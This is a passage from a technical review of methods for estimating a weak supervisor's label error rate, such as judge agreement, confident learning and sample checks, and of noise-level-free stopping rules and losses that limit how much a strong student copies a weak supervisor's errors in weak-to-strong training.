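Dawid and Skene published the classic method of this kind in 1979, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*. It handles any number of judges and answers, and gives each judge a separate error rate for each correct answer. It works in a loop:

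1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This method also assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. In 2015, Jaffe and colleagues derived a direct solution for binary labels, without the loop. As Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *FUSE*, it recovers each judge's accuracy separately for each correct answer, using how the judges' answers vary together in pairs and threes. It works even when one answer is more common. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses a related calculation on pairs and estimates how often answers are right from a few correct labels.

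A developer can partly test the independence assumption without ground truth. With four or more judges, each judge belongs to several groups of three, and every group should give the same estimate of that judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues use a similar consistency check. Large inconsistencies prove that the errors are dependent, but judges with dependent errors can also pass. Identical judges always do, because every group of three estimates their accuracy at 100%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that true accuracies on a finite test are fractions, so an irrational square root in the formula shows that the independence assumption is false. This exact check is too strict to be useful, because even judges whose errors are independent in the long run almost never have exactly independent errors on one test.

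Disagreement between judges guarantees a minimum number of errors. If two judges disagree on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 20 or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must be below a required accuracy. The alarm is never false, but it can miss any number of errors that the judges share.

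### Tests on language-model judges

When Lee and colleagues used Jaffe and colleagues' method to combine language-model judges, it chose correct answers less often than a simple average of the judges' scores in 7 of 10 settings. This is indirect evidence about the method's error-rate estimates, because combining the judges requires a stronger independence assumption than estimating their accuracies does. Lee and colleagues got better results by adjusting the threshold at which each judge's score counts as a "yes" until the scores looked as independent as possible.

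*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated different models' errors are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another for 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would imply 99.99%.

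Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if errors were independent, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli treated the human majority as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Human annotators' errors were less dependent on one another. Across three datasets, their votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models' votes. Methods that rely on independence may therefore work better for human supervisors than for models.

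More accurate judges can be worse for estimating error rates this way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, but 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate. For judges with 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56, the three-judge formula would estimate an error rate of about 3.4% instead of the true 8%. Pairs of one frontier judge and one small open judge had a correlation of 0.07, close to the zero correlation the formula assumes. But the formula requires three judges, so at least two would have to come from the same group, where the average correlation is higher.

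Judges may also agree more when they have less information. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that language models grading other models' use of software tools agreed with one another 79.1% of the time when they had the ground truth and 92.6% when they didn't. The paper attributes the higher figure to the prompt, which pushed the judges towards the same few verdicts. If agreement were treated as evidence of accuracy, the estimated error rate would be lower when the judges lacked the ground truth.

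### Confident learning and repeated training

Other estimators use a model's predictions in place of additional judges. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) introduced one of the best known in *Confident Learning*:

1. Train a classifier on the labels, and get a prediction for each item from a version that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the items that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
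3. If an item labelled "cat" has a predicted probability of "dog" above the dog threshold, count it as a probable dog with the wrong label.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of items with each label. The share of mismatches is the estimated error rate.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct class. A supervisor biased toward long answers violates this assumption. The classifier learns the bias and confidently predicts the supervisor's wrong labels. The method then finds few mismatches between predictions and labels, so its estimate of the error rate is far too low.

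A developer could instead use the strong student's predictions from before it sees any weak labels. The estimate would then depend on how accurate the student already is and which mistakes it shares with the supervisor. Kim and colleagues tested a similar method, using one model's answers to grade other models. Each grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistakes. A strong student would therefore tend to underestimate its supervisor's error rate.

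Disagreement between training runs can also be used to estimate the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly with different random choices and found that two runs disagreed on new, unlabelled items about as often as a single run was wrong. This happens if the runs are well calibrated as a group. Suppose 70% of runs answer "yes" to each of a set of yes-or-no questions. Two random runs disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If "yes" is correct for 70% of those questions, a random run is also wrong 42% of the time.

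When a small model supervises a larger one, a developer could estimate the supervisor's error rate by repeating its training and measuring how often the runs disagree. But the estimate depends crucially on calibration, which can't be verified without correct answers. If every run learns the same wrong rule, the runs agree and the estimated error is zero. The method also doesn't work for human supervisors, because nobody can retrain a person from scratch. Comparing several students trained on the same weak labels is no substitute, because they may all have copied the same mistakes.

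### Checking a small sample

The most direct approach is to have someone check a random sample of the supervisor's labels. If 60 of 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. This calculation doesn't require the supervisor's errors to be random or independent of anyone else's, because the randomness comes from how the developer chose the sample.

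In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert checked 400 labels for online shopping products on which an automatic labelling system and a panel of language models agreed. The expert rejected 12 and was unsure about 6. The clear rejections alone give an error rate of 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. Counting the unsure cases as errors would raise the rate to 4.5%. These estimates don't cover labels on which the system and the panel disagreed, which may well have been worse.

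The sample also has to come from the data the student will train on. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rate can depend on the outputs it reads, so a rate measured on one AI agent doesn't generally hold for another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had some success using labels from a related source to train a small network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. Averaging these predictions would estimate the supervisor's accuracy, and their calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.14 imply that the average would be off by at most 2 to 14 percentage points. The predictions became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

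A language-model judge can extend a small sample by grading all the other labels, as long as the developer corrects for the judge's own mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates those mistakes from items that people have also checked. Let q₁ be the share of correct labels that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong labels that it rejects. If it accepts a share p of all labels, the supervisor's accuracy is

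(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen's work in 1978. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct labels (q₁) but rejects only 60% of wrong ones (q₀). If it accepts 78.5% of the supervisor's labels, the supervisor seems to have an error rate of 21.5%, but the corrected figure is 30%. The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of q₀ and q₁. A sample of 200 of the supervisor's labels would contain about 60 wrong ones, so the estimate of q₀ would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

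Human checkers also make mistakes, so the sample measures the supervisor's agreement with the checker rather than with the truth, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and the checker 90%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 34% of items, and a developer who knows the checker's error rate can recover the supervisor's true error rate of 30%. If every one of the checker's mistakes is also one of the supervisor's, they disagree on only 20%, which underestimates the error rate by a third. The standard correction assumes independent errors, so here it would lower the estimate further.

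The result can also depend heavily on who does the checking. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one language-model judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each group's combined ratings were reliable by the usual statistical measures, so those measures did not reveal that the choice of group mattered.

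For the tasks that motivate weak-to-strong training, there may be no one qualified to check the labels. Even if experts could check some of them given enough time, those would probably be the easier ones. Suppose experts can check 70% of the questions, and the supervisor is wrong on 10% of those and 50% of the rest. They would estimate an error rate of 10% from their sample, but the true rate is 22%.

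A developer who has a trustworthy sample may not need δ, because they could use the sample as a validation set and keep the version of the student that scores best on it. In the photograph experiments of Song and colleagues, this worked better than stopping at the noise rate. A small sample can reveal a fairly large drop in accuracy because every version answers the same questions. If 7% of a student's answers change from right to wrong between two checks and 2% change from wrong to right, its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. With 200 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.1 points.

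## Stopping rules that do not use a noise level

A developer who can't estimate δ could still choose a stopping time from the weak labels and the training run alone. Bakushinskii's theorem means no such rule works for every kind of noise. But a rule can work when the noise behaves differently from the signal during training, and such rules exist in both inverse problems and machine learning.

### Quasi-optimality

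Quasi-optimality compares the estimate at time t with the estimate at time 2t, and chooses the t that minimises

‖x₂ₜ − xₜ‖

Between t and 2t, Showalter's filter changes by e^(−λt)(1 − e^(−λt)) in each direction. The change is close to zero both before the method starts to fit that direction and after it has finished. A small total change therefore suggests that the method has fitted the signal and barely started to fit the noise.

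In the earlier three-direction example, the expected values are:

| Time t | Squared change from t to 2t | Squared error at t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 9.2 |
| 69 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| 290 | 0.105 | 1.96 |
| 6,931 | 6.3 | 26.3 |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 101 |

The change has a useful minimum at about t = 290, where the squared error is 2% above the lowest possible. But the change is even smaller at t = 5, when the method has fitted the fast direction and hardly started on the medium one. It also shrinks to zero at the end, once the method has fitted everything, including the noise.

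Hubmer, Sherina and colleagues (2022) warn about both problems in *A numerical comparison of some heuristic stopping rules for nonlinear Landweber iteration*. They ignore the minimum that typically appears in the first few iterations, and they cap the total number of iterations. In their tests, they set the cap by hand after looking at several curves, including the true error, which is unknown in practice.

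### The Hanke-Raus rule

A second group of rules uses the misfit. The simplest, the heuristic discrepancy rule, minimises

√t · ‖y − Axₜ‖

While the method is fitting signal, the misfit falls faster than √t grows. Once mostly noise remains, the misfit levels off and the product rises. The Hanke-Raus rule refines this by combining the misfits at two times. It minimises

t · ⟨y − Axₜ, y − Ax₂ₜ⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Some authors also use the name Hanke-Raus for the simpler rule, among them *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, which proves that its error is of the best possible order if the misfit at the chosen time is close to δ. The rule then amounts to a discrepancy principle that supplies its own noise estimate.

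In the three-direction example, the simpler rule has a minimum at about t = 155, where the squared error is 2.03. That is a good stopping time, but the squared product there is only 9% below the preceding peak, so random variation in a single dataset could easily hide the minimum.

### The L-curve

The L-curve plots the logarithm of the misfit against the logarithm of the estimate's size, ‖xₜ‖. At first the misfit falls a lot while the estimate grows little. Later the estimate grows rapidly as it absorbs amplified noise, and the misfit falls little further. The plot often looks like the letter L, and the rule is to stop at its corner, the point of greatest curvature.

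The L-curve is one of the best-known rules of this kind, but it has no convergence proof, because its curvature doesn't seem to track the error. Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, found a version that does. They worked with Tikhonov regularization, which penalises large estimates instead of stopping early, and wrote the curvature as an expression in which only one factor can become large. Their rule keeps that factor and drops the rest. For Landweber iteration, the simplified rule minimises

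⟨xₜ, x₂ₜ − xₜ⟩

which is small when the estimate has almost stopped growing. Kindermann and Raik prove convergence for suitable noise, but at the best possible rate only if the signal's smoothness r is at most 1/2.

### What the noise has to look like

Kindermann (2011), in *Convergence Analysis of Minimization-Based Noise Level-Free Parameter Choice Rules*, proved that quasi-optimality and the Hanke-Raus rule converge for several methods, including Landweber iteration, if the noise meets a certain condition. In the form that Hubmer and colleagues give for the Hanke-Raus rule, there must be a constant C such that, for every small enough speed a,

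Σ (a/λᵢ)εᵢ² over directions with λᵢ ≥ a  ≤  C · Σ εᵢ² over directions with λᵢ < a

The left side measures the noise in directions faster than a, and the right side measures it in slower ones. The inequality therefore requires that, however long training has run, the model has not yet fitted a substantial part of the noise. If all the noise lies in fast directions, the right side is zero for any a below their speeds, so no constant C is large enough.

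Quasi-optimality and the simplified L-curve need a stricter version of the condition, in which each term on the right has an extra factor of λᵢ/a. The Hanke-Raus rule can therefore succeed where these two rules fail, but when they apply, they generally give smaller errors than Hanke-Raus.

Random noise usually meets a condition of this type. *The quasi-optimality criterion in the linear functional strategy* (2017) shows that noise with bounded moments does so with probability 1 in a wide class of moderately ill-posed problems. Bauer and Reiß (2007), in *Regularization independent of the noise level*, prove that choosing the number of steps in truncated SVD by quasi-optimality achieves the best possible rate on average.

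Ordinary noise can fail the condition when the singular values shrink extremely fast, as they do when someone reconstructs an earlier temperature from a later one. It can also fail when they shrink very slowly, because the true data can then be as irregular as the noise, and the rule can't tell them apart. The slow case matters more for a student, because the student's error corresponds to the error in the effect, and correct labels don't necessarily vary more smoothly than the supervisor's mistakes.

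A good rate also requires the signal's components to decay fairly regularly from fast directions to slow ones. The three-direction example has large gaps between its speeds, which is why it has a deep false minimum at t = 5. A student that learns a task in separate stages could pause in the same way, and quasi-optimality might then stop training after the first stage.

### Comparisons with the discrepancy principle

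Hubmer and colleagues tested four rules that do not use a noise level on six nonlinear problems, mostly from medical imaging or estimating physical properties. Each of the four rules worked on some problems and failed on others, and none was best overall. At higher noise levels, the true minima of the two misfit-based rules sometimes disappeared, and the rules then stopped at the false early minimum. The researchers rated the discrepancy principle good on all six problems, but the comparison favored it because it used the exact noise level and they chose its safety factor τ by hand for each problem, from 1.1 to 10.

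Singh and Sharma (2026), in *A Noise-Level-Free Parameter-Choice Rule for Iterated Lavrentiev Regularization*, study a rule of the Hanke-Raus type for a method whose regularization strength, αₖ, halves at every step. The rule computes a fixed number of steps and returns the one with the lowest value of

misfit² / αₖ²

Their noise condition is simpler than Kindermann's. It requires the misfit never to fall below some fixed fraction κ of the noise, so no estimate may come too close to the noisy data. Under this and other assumptions, they guarantee an error of order δ^(1/4), or √δ if the misfit at the chosen step is proportional to δ.

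These are some of their results, from a starting error of about 0.8:

| Problem and noise size | New rule | Discrepancy principle, τ = 1.9 | Discrepancy principle, τ = 12 | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, 10⁻⁴ | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
| One-dimensional, 10⁻⁷ | 0.0039 | 0.127 | 0.0357 | 0.0039 |
| Two-dimensional, 10⁻⁸ | 0.0205 | 0.0308 | 0.0143 | 0.0045 |
| Three-dimensional, 10⁻⁸ | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

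The new rule often did well, but it did not adapt much to the noise. On the two-dimensional problem, it chose step 2 at six of the seven noise levels, although the noise varied by a factor of 500 across those six. A fixed choice of step 2 would have done about as well.

The noise in the table is the simplest possible systematic error, since every measurement is off by the same amount. The estimates could fit it almost perfectly. The smallest misfit was about 10⁻⁵ of the noise in the two-dimensional problem and about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the three-dimensional one, so the theory gives almost no guarantee there. With random noise in the one-dimensional problem, the misfit stayed above 90% of the noise. When that random noise had size 10⁻⁷, the new rule had an average error of 0.0084, compared with 0.50 for the discrepancy principle with τ = 1.9. But another rule, which uses δ and was designed for this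 method, had an error of 0.0066, the best possible.

A rule that does not use a noise level has a clearer advantage when the stated noise level is wrong. Singh and Sharma generated data from a more accurate model than the one they used for reconstruction, so the true error in the data was much larger than the δ they gave the discrepancy principle. In the two-dimensional problem with a stated noise of 10⁻⁸, the discrepancy principle stopped too late, with an error of 0.051, while the new rule stopped at the best step, with an error of 0.014. A developer who estimates δ from the agreement between supervisors could easily set it too low as well.

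### Quasi-optimality for a student

A developer could apply quasi-optimality to a student by saving versions of it at times t and 2t and comparing their outputs on unlabelled questions. In the earlier two-pattern example, the truth is e₁ and the supervisor outputs e₁ + 0.5e₂. If the developer stops at the first minimum after the initial burst of learning, or trains to the end if there is none, the results are:

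| Speed of the error pattern | Quasi-optimality stops at | Squared error | Squared error with the discrepancy principle | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0006 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | Never | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | Never | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Quasi-optimality does better than the discrepancy principle in all three cases, even though the discrepancy principle uses the exact δ. When the student learns the error slowly, there is a clear pause between learning the truth and learning the error. When it learns the error as quickly as the truth or faster, there is no pause, and the student ends up copying its supervisor. The heuristic discrepancy rule would fail even in the first row, because √t times the misfit rises from the start.

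As with the discrepancy principle, whether quasi-optimality succeeds in the first row depends on which pattern is the error. If the truth were 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, the rule would again stop at 4.6, but the student's squared error would be 0.47, almost twice the supervisor's. The rule finds a pause in learning, and the developer has to assume that the student learns the truth before that pause.

Singh and Sharma's noise condition is even harder to satisfy. A student that can imitate its supervisor on every input eventually reaches zero misfit, which is below any fraction of δ. The condition can hold only if the student can't fit some of the supervisor's errors, or for a limited period of training.

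### Peak accuracy on held-out weak labels

The most common rule in machine learning is to stop when accuracy peaks on held-out labels that are as unreliable as the training labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, explain when this works. Suppose there are c classes and that each label has a probability η of changing to one of the other c − 1 classes, all equally likely. (Here η is the noise rate, not a step size.) There are two ways for a prediction to differ from the noisy label:

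- If the prediction is correct, it differs whenever the label has changed, which has probability η.
- If the prediction is wrong, it differs unless the label has changed to that same wrong class, so the probability is 1 − η/(c − 1).

Weighting these by how often the model is right and wrong gives

noisy error = (1 − clean error) × η + clean error × (1 − η/(c − 1))

which simplifies to

noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

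This relation between noisy error and clean error is a straight line. It slopes upwards if η is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. When it does, the version of the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error, and the developer can find it without knowing η.

Noise makes the minimum harder to see. With two classes and 30% noise, the noisy error rises only 0.4 points for each point of clean error, so a rise in clean error from 10% to 15% raises the noisy error from 34% to 36%. With 1,000 held-out labels, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, although comparing versions on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference.

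If the supervisor is a fixed function of the input, the noisy error is how often the student disagrees with it. This error falls each time the student copies another of the supervisor's mistakes, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the student copies the supervisor perfectly.

Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise at a uniform rate below the limit above is the only kind for which the method is guaranteed to work with every dataset and every set of candidate models. For other kinds, they assume the noise is class-preserving, meaning that each input's most likely noisy label is also its most likely true label. A fixed supervisor violates this assumption on every question it gets wrong, but a varied group of people might not if the correct answer is still the most common one on each question.

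Toner and Storkey expected the method to do poorly on asymmetric noise, but it did well. They tested image classifiers on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, and stopped training after ten epochs without improvement. In 93% of the 60 settings, held-out noisy labels did as well as held-out correct labels, within the variation between runs. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images for the datasets with other than symmetric noise, using cross-entropy:

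| Dataset and noise | Stopped by noisy labels | Stopped by correct labels | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, asymmetric | 95.3% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, asymmetric | 72.8% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 73.3% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
| MNIST, rate varies by input | 97.4% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| EMNIST, rate varies by input | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

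Noisy held-out labels stopped working well once the noise was no longer class-preserving. On MNIST with asymmetric noise, noisy and clean held-out labels gave the same results up to a noise rate of 33% and diverged just above it. The type of model also mattered. When Toner and Storkey used noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree under 42% pair noise, they lost 18 points of accuracy, but on the same data a neural network's noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Toner and Storkey say their theory doesn't fully explain why neural networks do so well.

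One likely reason is that these errors are still partly random, so learning them doesn't raise accuracy on held-out noisy labels. Learning a supervisor's consistent errors does raise accuracy on its held-out labels, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that stopping on held-out weak labels lost 10 points of performance gap recovered (PGR).

### Label Wave

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that needs no held-out labels. It works as follows:

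1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth out chance variation.
3. Save the model whenever the average reaches a new low.
4. Stop after the average has failed to reach a new low a set number of times, and use the saved model.

The rule comes from observing that, in image classifiers, the count falls while the network learns simple patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its other predictions. In the experiment that Yuan and colleagues use to explain the method, the count reached its first minimum at about the same time as the test error. After that point, the network no longer gave stable correct predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled training examples.

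Label Wave resembles quasi-optimality, since both select the time when the model changes least. But quasi-optimality compares the model at times t and 2t, which compensates for the natural slowing of training, while Label Wave compares one epoch with the next. In a student with fixed features, every pattern changes more and more slowly, so Label Wave's count of changed predictions may never rise again.

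Label Wave might still detect systematic errors if the student learns them in a separate, later phase. Suppose a student first learns the task and then adopts the supervisor's preference for long answers. Many of its predictions on long answers would change within a short period, and the count of changed predictions would rise. If the student learned the preference gradually, alongside the task, the count might not rise. A developer would also have to count changes more often than once per epoch, because a student can pass its peak within the first epoch.

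### AutoTSP

AutoTSP, the method that Kamabattula and colleagues compared with the noise-rate rule, uses only the training accuracy. It assumes that networks learn correct labels quickly and wrong ones slowly:

1. Record how much the training accuracy changes in each epoch, with the rises in one list and the falls in another.
2. Divide each list into blocks of five to seven entries and add up the changes in each block.
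3. In each list, find the first block with a below-average total. These two points mark the start and end of a stopping region.
4. Within the region, treat large gains in the highest training accuracy so far as progress and very small ones as a sign that the network is learning wrong labels. Stop where a run of epochs has the highest total after subtracting the small gains.

The third step needs averages over the whole run, so the developer has to train past the stopping point and go back to a saved version.

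On the eight combinations of photographs and noise described earlier, AutoTSP found the best epoch in four and came within about 2 percentage points of the best accuracy in the others. It beat the noise-rate rule in seven of the eight, although that rule used the exact noise rate. These results may somewhat overstate how well AutoTSP works, because Kamabattula and colleagues set its thresholds from experimental observations.

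Three of the four misses were with pair noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair noise, AutoTSP stopped late, when the network had learned 88% of the correct labels but 37% of the labels it had learned were wrong. At the best epoch, those figures were 65% and 28%. If a network learns wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones, as Llama did in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the rise in its training accuracy doesn't slow at a useful stopping point.

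### What the two groups of rules assume

The rules from inverse problems and those from machine learning look for different signs, but all of them assume that learning errors looks different from learning the task:

| Rule | Sign that the student is learning errors | When a supervisor's errors would not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-optimality | Outputs change faster again after a pause | The student learns the errors as fast as the task |
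| Hanke-Raus | Misfit stops falling quickly | The student fits the errors easily |
| L-curve | Outputs grow with little reduction in misfit | The errors don't require larger outputs |
| Held-out weak labels | Agreement on new questions falls | The errors follow a rule that applies to new questions |
| Label Wave | More predictions change between checks | The student learns the errors gradually |
| AutoTSP | Training accuracy rises more slowly | The student learns the errors as fast as the task |

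These rules rely on different signs, so one may work where another fails. For example, quasi-optimality can detect a habit copied from the supervisor if the student learns it late, but agreement on held-out labels can't. Even with a combination of rules, a developer can't determine which pattern is the truth.

### Testing the rules on a language model

A single set of training runs could compare all these rules on weak-to-strong training:

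1. Fine-tune several students on weak labels, and save each one at short intervals from early in the first epoch until well past the expected peak.
2. For every saved version, record its outputs on a fixed set of unlabelled questions, its agreement with the training labels, and its agreement with held-out weak labels.
3. Fix every threshold, averaging window and cap on training time in advance, then let each rule choose a version.
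4. Only then use the ground truth to compare the accuracy of each choice with the peak. To avoid overstating the peak, find it with half of the test questions and measure it with the other half.

The runs should include the three kinds of errors that Burns and colleagues compared at equal accuracy: a real weak model's errors, errors on the longest questions, and random errors. Runs with random errors would test whether a rule works at all on language models, and runs with the other two would test whether it still works when the student can learn the errors. The comparison also needs a simple baseline, such as a fixed number of training steps chosen on a different task. Without one, a rule that always stops early could appear to detect the supervisor's errors.

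## Ways to limit error copying other than stopping early

Stopping early shortens training on every label, right or wrong, so it helps only if the student learns the supervisor's mistakes later than the task. A developer could instead drop labels that are probably wrong, choose a different supervisor, or change the loss so that the student's own predictions can override a label. These methods rely on information that stopping early doesn't use, and some fail when the student is confidently wrong.

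### A loss that lets the student overrule a label

The term that rewards confident predictions, which reduced overfitting in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, works by mixing the student's own answer into the label. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes", f_w the supervisor's, and f̂ the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. The student minimises

(1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

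where CE is cross-entropy and α is the weight on the student's own answer. This is equivalent to training on the blended label

(1 − α)f_w + αf̂

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student's answer is "no". If α is 0, the student trains towards 0.9. If α is 0.75, the blended label is 0.225, so training favours "no".

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, the blended label in this example changes to "no" about 12% of the way through training. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early on, and later the student's answers tend to reinforce themselves. This is a little like early stopping, but it applies only to questions where the student and supervisor disagree.

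With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. When the gap between the models was large, it also reduced the possible gain from a perfect stopping rule to about a third of what it had been. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched its supervisor.

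The method also depends on the share of questions for which "yes" is correct. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". If "yes" were correct for only 20 of 100 questions, this cutoff would still mark 50 as "yes", at least 30 of them wrongly. A developer with unbalanced data would have to estimate this share, for example from the supervisor's predictions.

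The loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. If the correct answer in the example were "yes", the blended label would still be 0.225, and the student would learn to ignore a correct label. The loss also doesn't help a student that has already learned to copy the supervisor, because its confident answers are then the supervisor's. This may be why the loss recovered so little when each question included the supervisor's answer.

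A confidence loss can also keep the student from learning what the supervisor is meant to teach. Somerstep and colleagues couldn't change the loss for OpenAI's models, so they imitated a confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak supervisor and one from the strong model. The student became more accurate but learned less of the style the supervisor was supposed to teach.

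The large gains may not carry over to small models. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the confidence loss helped GPT-2 students only slightly on a harmlessness dataset. The experiments set α to 0.2 because the term was less stable with small batches. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student and the supervisor in the loss, gave more consistent gains. With this loss, confidently contradicting the supervisor instead of agreeing raises the loss by only 0.2 when the supervisor's confidence is 55%, but by 4.6 when it is 99%. The student can therefore easily depart from the supervisor's low-confidence labels, but not from its confident errors.

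### Why other regularizers did not replace stopping

In the fixed-feature theory, early stopping and weight decay have almost the same effect. With a penalty of strength μ on the distance from the starting weights, the student fits a share λ/(λ + μ) of each pattern. If training stops at time t instead, the share is 1 − e^(−λt). When μ is 1/t, the student fits about 1% of a pattern with λt = 0.01 and at least 99% of one with λt = 100 under either method. When λt is 1, it fits 50% with weight decay and 63% with early stopping.

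Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or from dropout, which switches off random units during training. LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes in the weights, didn't help at any rank they tried. A running average of the weights and a loss designed for noisy labels didn't help either. On the language tasks, however, stopping at the ideal time would have raised PGR by 10 points over the usual method of choosing when to stop using weak labels.

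Early stopping and other kinds of regularization may not be interchangeable. Dropout makes individual labels harder to memorise, but a student can learn a supervisor's habit without memorising any labels. Low-rank updates may still be enough for the student to learn a preference for long answers. Early stopping relies on the order in which the student learns things, which these methods don't necessarily preserve.

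The comparison is uneven, though, because Burns and colleagues describe their regularization trials as preliminary and not optimally tuned, while the figure for stopping early comes from choosing the best checkpoint using ground-truth labels. Ordinary weight decay also pulls weights towards zero, whereas the penalty that the theory equates with early stopping pulls them towards their pretrained values. Finally, the students in these trials were already poor at imitating weak labels, and Burns and colleagues note that regularization could matter more for students that fit the labels well.

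Adding random errors to the weak labels made the students imitate the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but the students didn't end up more accurate. Reducing agreement with the supervisor is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, since a student can stop copying the supervisor's correct labels along with its errors.

### Keeping the answers a supervisor repeats

A developer can also remove doubtful labels before training. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, 5% to 20% of each class. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

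Shi and colleagues filter by consistency instead, and then try to recover the questions that the filter removes:

1. The supervisor answers each mathematics problem ten times, with its working. Its most common answer becomes the label, and the share of the ten attempts that gave this answer becomes the confidence score.
2. A strong student trains on the labels above a chosen score.
3. This student answers the discarded problems several times, and the same kind of filter selects from its answers.
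4. A fresh copy of the original strong model trains on both sets of labels.

The method has a second stage because filtering makes the training problems easier and less varied. As Shi and colleagues raised the filtering threshold on MATH, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

| Student and benchmark | All weak labels | After stage one | After stage two | Ceiling |
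|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

Three of the four students beat a ceiling model trained on the datasets' own solutions. The supervisors' worked answers may have been better training material than those solutions. Fewer copied errors can't explain the result, because the datasets' solutions should contain hardly any errors to copy.

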